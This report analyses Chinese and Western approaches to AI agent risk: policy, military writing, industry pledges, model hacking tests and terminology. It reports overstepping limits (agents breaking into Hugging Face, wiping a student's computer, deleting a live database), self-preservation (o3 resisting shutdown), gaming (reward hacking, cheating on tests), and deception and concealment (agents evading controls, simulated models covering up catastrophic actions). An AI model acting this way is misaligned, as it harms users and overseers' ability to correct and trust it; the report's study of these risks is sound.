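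These aims conflict when a safety check delays a product, though some Chinese experts think safety will help China win. In January, Wu Jiangxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told a cybersecurity conference that countries were competing mainly over who could spread AI through the economy most efficiently, according to Huanqiu's *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (2026) ("How to guard against the new challenges of generative AI"). He reasoned that power companies and banks would not dare to adopt AI widely until they knew how much damage its errors could do and who would be responsible. The same report lists "ideological infiltration" among the technology's risks, along with misuse and flaws in models.

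The concern with ideology appears in agent policy. Xinhuanet's grading scheme requires a political review for government agents, and the May Opinions call for agents to help with "public opinion guidance". Framework 3.0's principle on human control repeats, almost word for word, a passage from Xi's speech of 17 July as Xinhua quoted it. TC260 seems to have added the principle's opening reference to loss of control over agents' behaviour, applying Xi's general instruction to the systems its experts were most worried about.

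In the same speech, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching" the concept of national security in AI. He was objecting to technology barriers and to states that put their own security above that of others. But China's own doctrine is broad enough to treat an online rumour, a faulty plugin and a foreign chip ban as threats to national security.

### Supply cut-offs and China's own export controls

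Framework 3.0 reflects this doctrine most clearly in its entry on supply chains. TC260 writes that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to create barriers and maliciously block the global AI supply chain, creating a risk of 断供 ("supply cut-off") for chips, software, tools and services. The 2024 version had a similar entry but did not mention services. Services matter particularly for agents because many agents send every request to a model on another company's servers.

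Calling this a safety risk makes engineering sense, because security engineers usually count keeping a system available as part of their job. Suppose a hospital's booking agent depends on a foreign model and the supplier cuts off access. The agent may have cancelled a patient's old appointment without making the new one, and the patient is left without an appointment whether the cause was a trade sanction or a software fault.

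TC260 claims more than it needs to for this argument. It lists cut-offs among AI's inherent risks, alongside defective plugins, but a foreign government's decision is not a flaw in the technology. It also describes the cut-offs as malicious, and no engineer can test for malice. The hospital needs a backup model ready whatever the reason for the cut-off, and any reliable supplier could provide it.

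Replacing a foreign model with a Chinese one gives the hospital *kekong* only in the sense of independence. Results varied widely between models in Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, so the switch could even make the agent behave worse, and the hospital would have to test each model it was considering.

A month after the framework came out, China proposed its own restrictions in a draft dated 16 October, which would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until a final list takes effect,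 exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Under the draft, a bank in Jakarta could use a restricted Chinese agent through an app, and no export licence would be needed. But the developer would need Beijing's permission to give the bank its own copy to run on a server in Indonesia. A bank that relied on the app could develop the dependence that TC260 warns Chinese companies about, because the app, unlike a local copy, would stop working if the service were withdrawn.

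The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. That aim is plausible for copies that run on somebody else's machine. But the controls exempt public technology, which includes the models that are easiest to misuse, presumably because it is too late to control them. Placing agents on the list suggests that the government also sees them as an asset worth keeping from rivals.

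### The balance between cyber attack and defence

Chen Yixin writes that AI has brought cybersecurity into a new stage of industrial-scale discovery of software flaws, fully automatic attack and defence, and AI fighting AI (漏洞工业化、攻防全自动、AI对AI). He fears that some countries can now find flaws in bulk and link them into a complete attack, which would put China's power grids, banks and other critical systems at risk.

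TC260 similarly writes in Framework 3.0 that AI's uneven development upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. A better model can help defenders as well as attackers. The balance shifts when one side has the model first, or when attackers act faster than defenders can install fixes. Neither of the American models that the minister named is sold in China, so Chinese defenders could fall behind even if such models made most software safer.

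Civilian scientists share the concern. In *人工智能赋能网络空间安全* ("AI for cybersecurity"), published in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Chen Kai, Li Ding, Meng Guozhu and colleagues (2026) write that AI-supported attacks are becoming harder to spot and change faster, while the state urgently expects a high level of security. Ordinary users got an example when a small team in California said it had used AI to build a "worm", a program that spreads by itself, which could compromise millions of WeChat accounts. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) links the hacking ability of new models to Beijing's changing view of AI's dangers.

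The fear of a shifted balance is reasonable, and Martin reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance led by the United States, gave a similar warning in June. Reports of software flaws have since reached record levels, but there is little evidence yet of a proportionate rise in cyberattacks. The threat can also come from China. Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, had used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product.

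Some Chinese security scholars focus on non-state groups rather than states. In March, Tsinghua CISS published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effects on international security"), a collection of six essays about terrorists, international criminal gangs and similar groups. An agent that lowers the skill needed for an attack helps these groups more than it helps a large state, which already employs skilled attackers.

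### Military writers on speed and judgement

The armed forces discuss AI openly in *PLA Daily* (解放军报), the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands them. Its editorials give the military leadership's views. Individual officers or military academics usually write the articles on its theory pages, so these show which arguments the leadership is willing to print and shouldn't be read as doctrine or orders. Most of the articles below are about AI that supports a commander, including tools that only give advice. But military writers now use the term *zhinengti* too. In August the newspaper's website published *把握军事智能体建设规律* ("Grasping the laws of building military agents").

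Writers who argue for faster adoption do so because they fear losing to a quicker opponent. A 14 July article, *推动智能化指挥控制能力跃升* (2026) ("Promoting a leap in intelligent command and control"), argues that modern battle is complex enough to require intelligent command systems. In October, *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026) ("Grasping the timing and trend of military AI") opened with Engels, who wrote that new technology almost forces armies to change how they fight, often against their commanders' wishes. Chen Yixin similarly writes that whoever uses algorithms to sense, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative. The fear of a quicker opponent explains why an army feels it has to adopt AI, but it is not evidence that a particular system is reliable enough to use.

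The doubts are about judgement. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* ("A close look at uncertainty in intelligent command", 5 November 2026) accepts that AI has made the battlefield more transparent, but argues that uncertainty remains in every link of the chain of command and is now harder to see. Suppose a system marks a vehicle on the commander's screen as an enemy missile launcher. The mark may rest on a blurred image, training pictures of a different vehicle model, and a second program's guess about where the vehicle was heading. A scout would probably have reported some of those doubts, but the screen shows only a red symbol.

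On 3 December another article, *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) ("How commanders' skills can meet the challenge of algorithms"), divided the work between algorithms, which calculate quickly, recognise patterns and handle masses of information, and commanders, who understand complex situations, make value judgements and bear final responsibility. The writer considers commanders irreplaceable. This describes well who should decide, but it leaves open whether an officer with ten seconds to accept a recommendation is really making the decision.

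Drone groups make that problem worse. An officer can't approve every movement of 200 drones, so he has to approve the mission and let the drones coordinate their own movements. Framework 3.0 warns that one faulty robot can set off a chain of accidents, and this warning also covers unmanned groups. A malfunction that might crash a few drones in a light show could look like an attack during a border patrol, and the other side could shoot back before either commander knew what had happened.

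The best Chinese evidence on escalation comes from universities. Xu Wei of Tsinghua University and colleagues ran 14,400 simulated decisions with 12 leading models in scenarios such as war and pandemics, according to Concordia's newsletter. Many models chose catastrophic actions without a malicious prompt and then tried to cover them up. Models that reasoned better were often riskier. The models were playing roles in invented crises, and the study doesn't show that any army would give them such powers. Xi agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

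### Rivals' tools or systems out of control?

These texts could mean either that the security apparatus sees agents mainly as tools that rivals can use against China, or that it also fears its own systems could escape control.

The first reading fits the minister's article best. Nearly all of his risks involve an opponent, and he presents dependence on foreign technology as a danger in itself. The relay warning also fits this reading. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS told AFP that China also worries about other countries using "security" to restrict Chinese technology. That worry would give officials a reason to play down risks that might justify a slowdown.

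The WeChat post of 17 September is the strongest evidence for the second reading. In it, the ministry described agents that cooperated on their own to evade people's controls, and told users to be ready to stop their own agents. It didn't claim that OpenAI or the American government had sent the agents to the wiki. Still, the agents were American and the story reflected badly on an American company, so the post also served China's rivalry with the United States, and its advice covers Chinese agents only by implication.

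Outside observers disagree about how important this fear is. Kevin Xu, who founded an American technology hedge fund, told AFP that the effect of agents acting without human oversight on cybersecurity "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said that Beijing sees AI as closer to electricity or the car, which regulation can manage, but that recent incidents had made it a higher priority. Neither man speaks for the government, and both could be right, since officials can consider a danger urgent and still expect to manage it.

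On balance, the Ministry of State Security's strategic thinking is mainly about rivalry. The ministry also fears runaway agents, but that fear is newer and less developed. Military writers come closer to worrying about China's own systems, because Chinese officers would have to rely on them. But these writers mostly fear that a commander will trust a bad recommendation, rather than that a machine will resist its commander.

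A warning from the ministry about a Chinese company's agent would be much better evidence for the second reading. Smaller accidents are already happening in China. China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026) ("As autonomy grows, how can AI agents keep within safe limits?") reports one that Xu Ke of Tsinghua University described at a computing congress in October. A student had asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, but the agent tried it on the student's work computer and wiped all the data. Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, told the congress that investigators must be able to trace an agent to the people or companies behind it. Another speaker proposed four limits that would apply to Chinese and foreign agents alike: an agent should never set its own final goals, approve its own improvements, expand its own resources, or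 expand its own permissions.

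## Does official concern change what Chinese companies do?

ByteDance and Alibaba removed their chatbot personas in July 2026 because a binding rule was about to take effect. No comparable rule exists yet for agents that carry out tasks, so officials have relied on warnings, voluntary guidance and industry promises. Companies have made four sets of promises since December 2024, and their published tests and release decisions give some idea of how they have acted on these promises.

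### Four sets of promises

CAICT's industry alliance launched the AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. The first 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. They promised to fund safety teams, test their models by attacking them ("red teaming"), protect data and infrastructure, and be more open with outsiders. They also promised research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots. Concordia AI called this the strongest collective position Chinese industry had taken on AI safety, although nobody could enforce the commitments. CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying them out.

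By January 2026, 22 companies had signed, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research report on AI safety governance"). In July 2025, 18 companies had disclosed a total of 43 practices, on subjects such as red-teaming methods and emergency response. The disclosures were self-reported, and CAICT wrote that future testing could establish whether such disclosures were true and the practices effective, which suggests it had not yet checked them systematically.

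In July 2025, members of CnAISDA, the coalition that represents China abroad on AI safety, launched the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, with CAICT in the lead. IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) lists its seven commitments. Companies commit to red-teaming a model before they release or update it, and to taking "appropriate" safety measures when they open-source one. The framework adds international cooperation and the prevention of misuse in high-risk fields to the earlier commitments. It does not mention agents, although the 2024 signatories had singled them out for research.

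In July 2026, the Internet Society of China released a pact on how AI agents collect, process and use personal data. The first 31 signatories included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud business Volcengine, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Officials from MIIT and the market regulator attended the launch, and CAICT's chief engineer explained the text. 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026) reports that signatories will control risks at each stage of data handling, but describes no procedure for checking whether they do. It gives more space to one signatory's chief executive, who praises his company's commitment to privacy.

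The broadest pact is the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development, which CAICT and 19 other organisations released on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. According to 财经网, it carries out the call for industry self-discipline that the government made in its May policy on agents.

| Promise | Who made it | Main subject | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17 companies, later 22 | Safety teams, testing, transparency and research | Companies report to CAICT |
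| Commitments Framework, July 2025 | CnAISDA members, for companies to sign | The same, plus misuse and international cooperation | CAICT planned disclosures and tests |
| Personal data pact, July 2026 | 31 companies at first | How agents handle personal data | No procedure reported |
| Self-Discipline Convention, November 2026 | 20 organisations | Trust, connections between agents, security and wider use | Industry bodies and the public |

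### What the November convention adds

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the convention's eight measures as trust systems, shared infrastructure, interoperability, security, governance, user protection, use in industry and wider access. About half are meant to make agents more useful and more common.

Under the security measure, signatories are to assess risks in advance, monitor running agents and cut them off when they behave abnormally. They are also to "strive" (努力) to use models, plugins and skills from reliable sources. Science and Technology Daily quotes three dangers they want to prevent: unauthorised operations, privacy leaks and 行为失控 ("loss of control over behaviour"). The CAC named the same three when it explained the May policy, so official concern clearly affects what companies write.

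It is harder to tell whether the convention affects what they build. The founders promise to accept supervision by industry organisations and the public, but the public can't see an agent's permission settings or incident logs. A commentary on DoNews says the convention has no binding force. It proposes three practical signs of progress: users know what they have authorised, agents leave records when they work together, and somebody can find and stop a failure.

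Tencent says it already does much of this. Its vice-president Zhu Dianjun told Science and Technology Daily that the company sets limits on each agent's identity and permissions, automatically blocks high-risk operations and logs every tool call. He also said people can monitor, interrupt and stop the agents, which makes them *kekong* (可控, "controllable") in the engineering sense. He gave no figures for how often the blocking works.

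Some of the most important developers may not have joined the convention. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) names 18 of the 20 founders, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. These three make open models that anyone can build an agent on. The founders it names are mostly phone makers, internet platforms and security firms, which suits a convention about connecting agents across products. CAICT's deputy head, Ao Li, said that connections between different companies' agents were still in technical trials.

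### CAICT's framework for developers

CAICT's January 2026 report also sets out a practical framework called "two horizontals, three verticals" (两横三纵). The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are developing a model, deploying it and using it. A company is supposed to have both rules and technical tools at each of the three stages. For agents, CAICT recommends four main measures:

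- Guardrails limit an agent's permissions in sensitive situations. CAICT's example is OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which pauses if the user leaves while it is working in an email or bank account, and asks for confirmation before important actions.
- Identity checks cover both the people who give an agent work and the outside tools it uses.
- Rights assessments examine whether the agent respects its users and the makers of the apps it operates. An agent that reads a shopping app's screen, for example, may collect data that the app's owner never agreed to share.
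- Tests for deception look for models that follow the rules only on the surface. Testers can mislead a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, or disguise a test of dangerous abilities as a routine task. They can also monitor its written reasoning along with its answers.

The fourth measure goes well beyond the settings and passwords in most official advice. CAICT takes the problem seriously enough to cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, but all its examples of testing for deception come from Western companies and researchers. Its Chinese examples are mostly about filtering content, scanning software for flaws and managing data. Since the report is meant to collect good practice, CAICT probably found little work on deception by Chinese companies to include.

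CAICT also explains why a company might sign a pledge and change little. AI safety usually belongs to one business department, while the necessary changes involve research, IT and legal staff. CAICT's heading for this problem is 小部门难以撬动大集团 ("a small department can hardly move a large group"). Companies that build on somebody else's model often don't know how the developer trained it, so they can only add filters and guardrails afterwards.

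### Published tests

DeepSeek signed the 2024 commitments, which include rigorous safety testing. About a year later it released its V3.2 model, apparently without any safety testing, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have tested the model and kept the results private, but that would be hard to reconcile with its promise of transparency.

Some Chinese companies show signs of change. In October 2026, AI Safety in China reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that DeepSeek had methods for reducing reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. DeepSeek's work deals directly with the kind of misalignment seen when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while cheating on a test. It also has a commercial benefit, because a coding agent that fakes its results is a poor product. The influence of ByteDance's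 safety department is harder to assess from outside, and the best evidence of it would be a launch that the department delayed.

Companies publish far more about what their agents can do. Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its October 2026 model, gives agent results for coding, finance and document analysis. It also reports that false claims fell from 23.4 to 8.3 per cent on a deliberately difficult internal test. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a detailed account, mentions no test of whether the model exceeds its permissions or resists being stopped.

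Foreign governments have filled part of the gap. American and British evaluators tested the earlier Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, against 24 per cent for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. NIST, the American standards agency, says GLM-5.2 had been the most capable open model for such work. K3 still trailed the best closed models by a long way. It never ran code of its choice in 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Moonshot then released K3's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model.

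### Two releases, two ways to limit hacking

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in became public. The company had trained the model in controlled environments to find software flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and gave access only to selected security partners.

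The two-week delay gave defenders a head start. Zhipu says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more. But two weeks is short, because even if a software maker writes a fix in that time, its customers still have to install it. Zhipu also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were out. Its warning about the model's power also served as advertising.

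Moonshot tried to make its model worse at hacking. It had found that Kimi's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach that skill. The skill came from security material mixed into general training data and from security exercises among the model's practice tasks. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding work.

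It then compared the released model with a version trained without the filtering. Each version received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The tasks used recently disclosed flaws in products such as the Linux kernel. The unfiltered version succeeded in 90.5 per cent of tasks and the released version in 81.0 per cent.

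The released model therefore fails about twice as often, in 19 per cent of tasks instead of 9.5 per cent. But the previous model, K3, scored only 33 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase. Maier rightly values the comparison, because companies seldom publish one, but considers the effect modest.

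AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's stated principle that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In practice, this means keeping their hacking ability below that of closed models that have been public for at least three months. The limit will therefore rise as American companies release models that are better at hacking. It also doesn't account for the fact that a closed model's owner can refuse a criminal's request or cancel his account. A criminal who cannot get help from the strongest model may gain a lot from a slightly weaker one that runs on his own computer.

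Official concern may have influenced Moonshot. The company's conduct fits Beijing's worries about cyberattacks, but that does not prove that Beijing caused it. A week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. Moonshot almost certainly made its decision before that draft appeared, because it had to remove the data before it trained the model. The foreign tests of K3 may also have influenced the decision, as may American plans to regulate open models, which Axios mentions.

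### What security firms sell

Zhou Hongyi founded the security company Qihoo 360 and sits on China's top political advisory body. At its annual meeting in March 2026, he warned that "hacker agents" had transformed cyber warfare and that traditional defences were not intelligent enough to cope, according to CoinGeek. He recommended that the state support companies with both security and AI skills, a group that includes 360, in developing security agents to protect critical infrastructure and factories. Zhou also argued that large models only become useful to businesses once they are turned into agents, so he was promoting wider use of agents as well as protection against them.

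His warning has some basis, since 360's own agent has already found weaknesses in OpenClaw products. An agent can examine far more code than a person in the same time, so it is reasonable to use agents to defend against automated attacks.

The firms' commercial interest has more effect on which dangers they leave out. In Zhou's account, the danger comes from an enemy's agent, and the customer's own agent is good. But a security agent needs wide access to a company's network and is able to break into systems. If it misreads an order or pursues its task too aggressively, it could do more damage than an AI office assistant. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also doing security exercises. Buyers therefore have reason to ask who can stop a security agent, which is an awkward question for a firm selling it as the remedy.

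360, Qi An Xin and Sangfor are among the convention's founders, so they also help to set the industry's promises. Their experience is useful for the clauses on monitoring and plugins, but they profit if customers decide that compliance means buying more monitoring.

### Can voluntary measures work?

Sceptics have good evidence that a company can sign a safety commitment without changing much. DeepSeek's release of V3.2 is one example, and weak safeguards on open models are another. Zhipu had also signed the 2024 commitments, yet The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation that placed its GLM-5.2 a few months behind the leading American models in ability but far behind them in safety.

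Companies are also under pressure to deploy agents quickly, partly because of the State Council's adoption target. In July 2026, the CAC proposed an international initiative on connecting agents, which calls for progress from "controllable interaction" to "autonomous coordination" (从“可控交互”向“自主协同”), according to Yicai. It also calls for responsible release and safety throughout an agent's life. But deployment is easier for managers to measure than safety, because they can count deployed agents but not prevented accidents.

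Supporters of voluntary measures reply that these texts are often an early stage of regulation. The CAC already relies on voluntary standards when it reviews chatbots, and one of those standards grew out of TC260's 2024 guidance. The government ordered a mandatory standard for agents within two months of the May policy. A company that starts keeping logs and limiting permissions now will have less to rebuild when that standard arrives.

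General law is also changing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes an October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law that added AI oversight. It also describes a standard that grades the severity of AI incidents on four levels and covers harmful content, data incidents and cyberattacks. The standard has no separate category for an agent that breaks rules by itself, but Concordia thinks the standard's reporting channels could eventually help with more advanced risks.

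The reply is persuasive for products that a company runs on its own servers. If a regulator tightens the rules in 2027, Tencent can change all its agents overnight. The reply is much weaker for open weights because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, nobody can recall them. A mandatory standard could require a Chinese company to add controls to an agent built on K3.1 Pro, but it would not affect a criminal abroad who had already downloaded the model.

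Beijing has so far accepted that risk. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* concludes that officials did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as unacceptable, and notes that such releases put Chinese technology into workflows around the world. Officials do see the danger, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* says the government may introduce 分级管理 ("tiered governance"), which could mean stricter conditions for more dangerous models. To be effective, those conditions would have to apply before a company publishes the weights. Zhipu's two-week delay shows that a company can pause before releasing a model, but Zhipu itself chose the length of the delay and decided when the model was ready.

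## Where do Chinese and Western accounts of agent risk agree and differ?

Channel NewsAsia reported in September 2026 that Americans were debating whether AI could threaten humanity, while Chinese policymakers largely saw it as powerful but governable. A common version of this contrast for agents is that China worries about security problems, such as hijacked agents and stolen passwords, while the West worries about misalignment.

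Comparisons of Chinese and Western accounts can easily mislead because the documents were written for different purposes. CNCERT wrote its OpenClaw alert to tell people which settings to change that week, whereas an American developer's safety framework may cover models that don't exist yet. The two would differ even if the same people had written both. It is fairer to compare CNCERT's alert with another practical list of security risks, TC260's framework with the work of another standards agency, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's thresholds with another laboratory's. The European Union's code for the most advanced models has no exact Chinese counterpart, but the closest is the Chinese standard for generative AI, because both are voluntary texts that help a company satisfy binding rules.

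### How Western bodies define agent risk

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the American standards agency, issued its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) in January. The request defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them, but it covers only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves. China's May 2026 policy has no such threshold, so a chatbot with web search and memory might count as an agent there but falls outside NIST's request.

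NIST divides the new risks into three classes: attacks through the data a model learns from or reads, back doors planted in a model, and harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with. Its examples of the third include models that "otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". This American security document therefore covers misalignment, but only as a threat to the confidentiality, availability or integrity of computer systems.

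OWASP, an open-source community of security specialists, published a list of ten agent risks in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 people contributed, and the reviewers included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Nine of the ten risks are hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges, poisoned components, unexpected code execution, false memories, forged messages between agents, failures that spread, and polished explanations that persuade people to approve harmful actions.

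The last is "rogue agents", which *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) associates with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Its example is an incident at the coding platform Replit, where an agent deleted a company's live database. CNCERT also warned that agents might delete core production data, but classed this as 误操作 ("misoperation"). The owner loses the data either way, but OWASP's heading suggests an agent acting against its owner, while CNCERT's suggests a mistake.

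Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but has no power to regulate them. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* defines the risk from autonomous systems as misuse that escalates out of control, or harmful action "without meaningful human oversight". The institute studies models' ability to evade human controls and their tendency to do so. Shanghai AI Laboratory's experiments also cover both abilities and tendencies.

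The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, gives the most exact definition of loss of control, describing it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The code applies to models rather than to the agents that companies build on them, although developers must consider the surrounding software. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies.

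Google DeepMind uses almost the same words in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which describes misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations". The company published this a week after TC260 released version 2.0 of its own framework. Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a higher risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework have also tied safeguards to what a model can do, so they deal with agents mainly as one use of a capable model.

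Those three companies and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, whose *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) explains that agents share many of their models' risks and add others because of what they can do and access. TC260 makes a similar distinction by classifying model flaws as inherent risks and agent risks as application risks.

### Chinese terms and their closest equivalents

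| Chinese term | Closest Western term | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 智能体 (*zhinengti*), "agent" | NIST's "AI agent system" | NIST looks for lasting changes outside the system; the Chinese word also covers chatbot characters |
| 安全 (*anquan*) | "Safety and security", as in the EU chapter's title | The Chinese word often includes political security |
| 失控 (*shikong*) | "Loss of control", as the EU code defines it | The Chinese word can also mean one malfunction that somebody soon corrects |
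| 可控 (*kekong*) | Able to be directed, modified and shut down | In industrial policy it also means independent of foreign suppliers |
| 行为偏离预期, "behaviour departs from expectations" | "Misalignment" | The Chinese phrase describes what an observer sees; the English word suggests a cause in the model's goals |
| 权限滥用, "permission abuse" | OWASP's "identity and privilege abuse" | A close match, but both terms miss harm that an agent does within its permissions |
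| 价值观对齐, "value alignment" | Alignment with "human values" in the EU code | In Xinhuanet's grading scheme the values are officially approved ones; the EU's example is respect for fundamental rights |

English usage of "safety" and "security" also shifts. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American AI Safety Institute became CAISI. A Chinese translator would normally use 安全 for both "Safety" and "Security" in the British names. In its own English translations, TC260 calls itself a committee on "Cybersecurity" and its publication a "Safety" framework.

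The English term "loss of control" is no better settled than *shikong*. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked how Britain's technology department defined it and whether other departments used the same definition. The minister's answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described research on models that evade human control but gave no definition. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, reviewed definitions from AI, aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, then proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The weak sense of *shikong* fits best under deviation. Always translating the word as "loss of control" makes a Chinese notice about a malfunctioning trading program sound like a warning about strict loss of control.

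*Kekong* can also refer to just one part of a system. AIIA, the industry alliance that CAICT manages, asks for 权限可控 ("controllable permissions") in its guide to OpenClaw-type agents. An agent with access to only one folder could meet that request even if it ignored every instruction about what to do there. The EU definition is about control over the model's behaviour, which is harder to achieve than control over its access.

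The phrase "behaviour departs from expectations" is easier to apply than "misalignment" because a tester can record that an agent disabled a shutdown script without first deciding whether the agent has goals. But the phrase could also cover a simple bug, which needs a different fix from misalignment. TC260 partly solves this by listing the behaviour it means, such as deceiving evaluators and bypassing protections.

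The term "permission abuse" fails in a different way, because a well-functioning agent can do harm within its permissions. On 9 March 2026, Anthropic (2026) told NIST that the agency's frameworks had no terms for this kind of harm. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to delete emails from a particular sender and period. The user means only emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes all those that meet either. CNCERT's alert, published the next day, included mistakes of this kind among its four main risks, so the Chinese emergency team had a category that Anthropic thought NIST's frameworks lacked.

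Another of Anthropic's examples is hard to describe in either vocabulary. A company bars an agent from its personnel system, but the agent works out people's salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. It had permission to read every file it used. NIST's standard definition of a security incident does not fit because the agent arguably had lawful authority, and "misoperation" does not fit because the agent may have understood its task perfectly. TC260's closest description is probably an agent that strays from the path it should follow, but an investigator would still not know which path the company had in mind.

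### Priorities on six points

| Point | Chinese texts | Western texts | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | First of TC260's four agent risks; national standards on identity codes | One of OWASP's ten risks; a research priority for NIST | Small |
| Prompt injection | First in CNCERT's alert | In NIST's first class of risk; a cause of OWASP's "goal hijack" | Small |
| Misalignment and deception | One of TC260's 17 inherent risks; a main subject of Shanghai's tests | One of NIST's three classes; central to loss of control in the EU code | Depends on the type of document |
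| Political content | Central to the approval of chatbots; a review for government agents | Absent from NIST's request and OWASP's list; the EU code covers manipulation | Large |
| Supply chains and foreign dependence | Poisoned plugins and foreign cut-offs | Compromised tools; American leadership | Small on plugins, large on dependence |
| Thresholds that stop development or release | Red zone in Shanghai's framework; CAC review of public chatbots | Company reviews before launch; risk limits under the EU code | Small between laboratories, larger between companies |

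Chinese and Western accounts agree most closely on prompt injection, because the weakness comes from how language models read text, whoever builds them. Anthropic described to NIST the same problem that CNCERT described to OpenClaw users. The EU code's list of risk sources includes the removal of a model's guardrails but not hidden instructions in web pages, because the code focuses on models.

Chinese and American work on agent identity is also similar. In February 2026 CAISI launched a programme on agent standards, with research on security and identity as one of its three parts. Chinese officials also want agents to register on platforms, while the American programme relies on industry-led standards and, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), voluntary guidelines. Both governments also have an economic motive. NIST fears that insecure agents would slow adoption and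 make the United States less competitive, and TC260 calls innovation its first priority.

Engineers in both countries have also concluded that existing security methods are useful but insufficient. In January 2026 CAICT wrote that AI risks were harder to test and defend against than traditional network and data risks, and that older management systems did not fit them well. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among those who answered CAISI's request that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adaptation.

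#### Misalignment in two standards agencies

NIST and TC260 have treated misalignment in similar ways. NIST's April 2024 draft guidance on generative AI mentioned misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour. The final version in July left them out, as Anthropic points out in its letter. TC260 also dropped deception when it began turning its 2024 guidance into a national standard. Both returned to the subject in 2026, NIST with its request in January and TC260 with Framework 3.0 in September.

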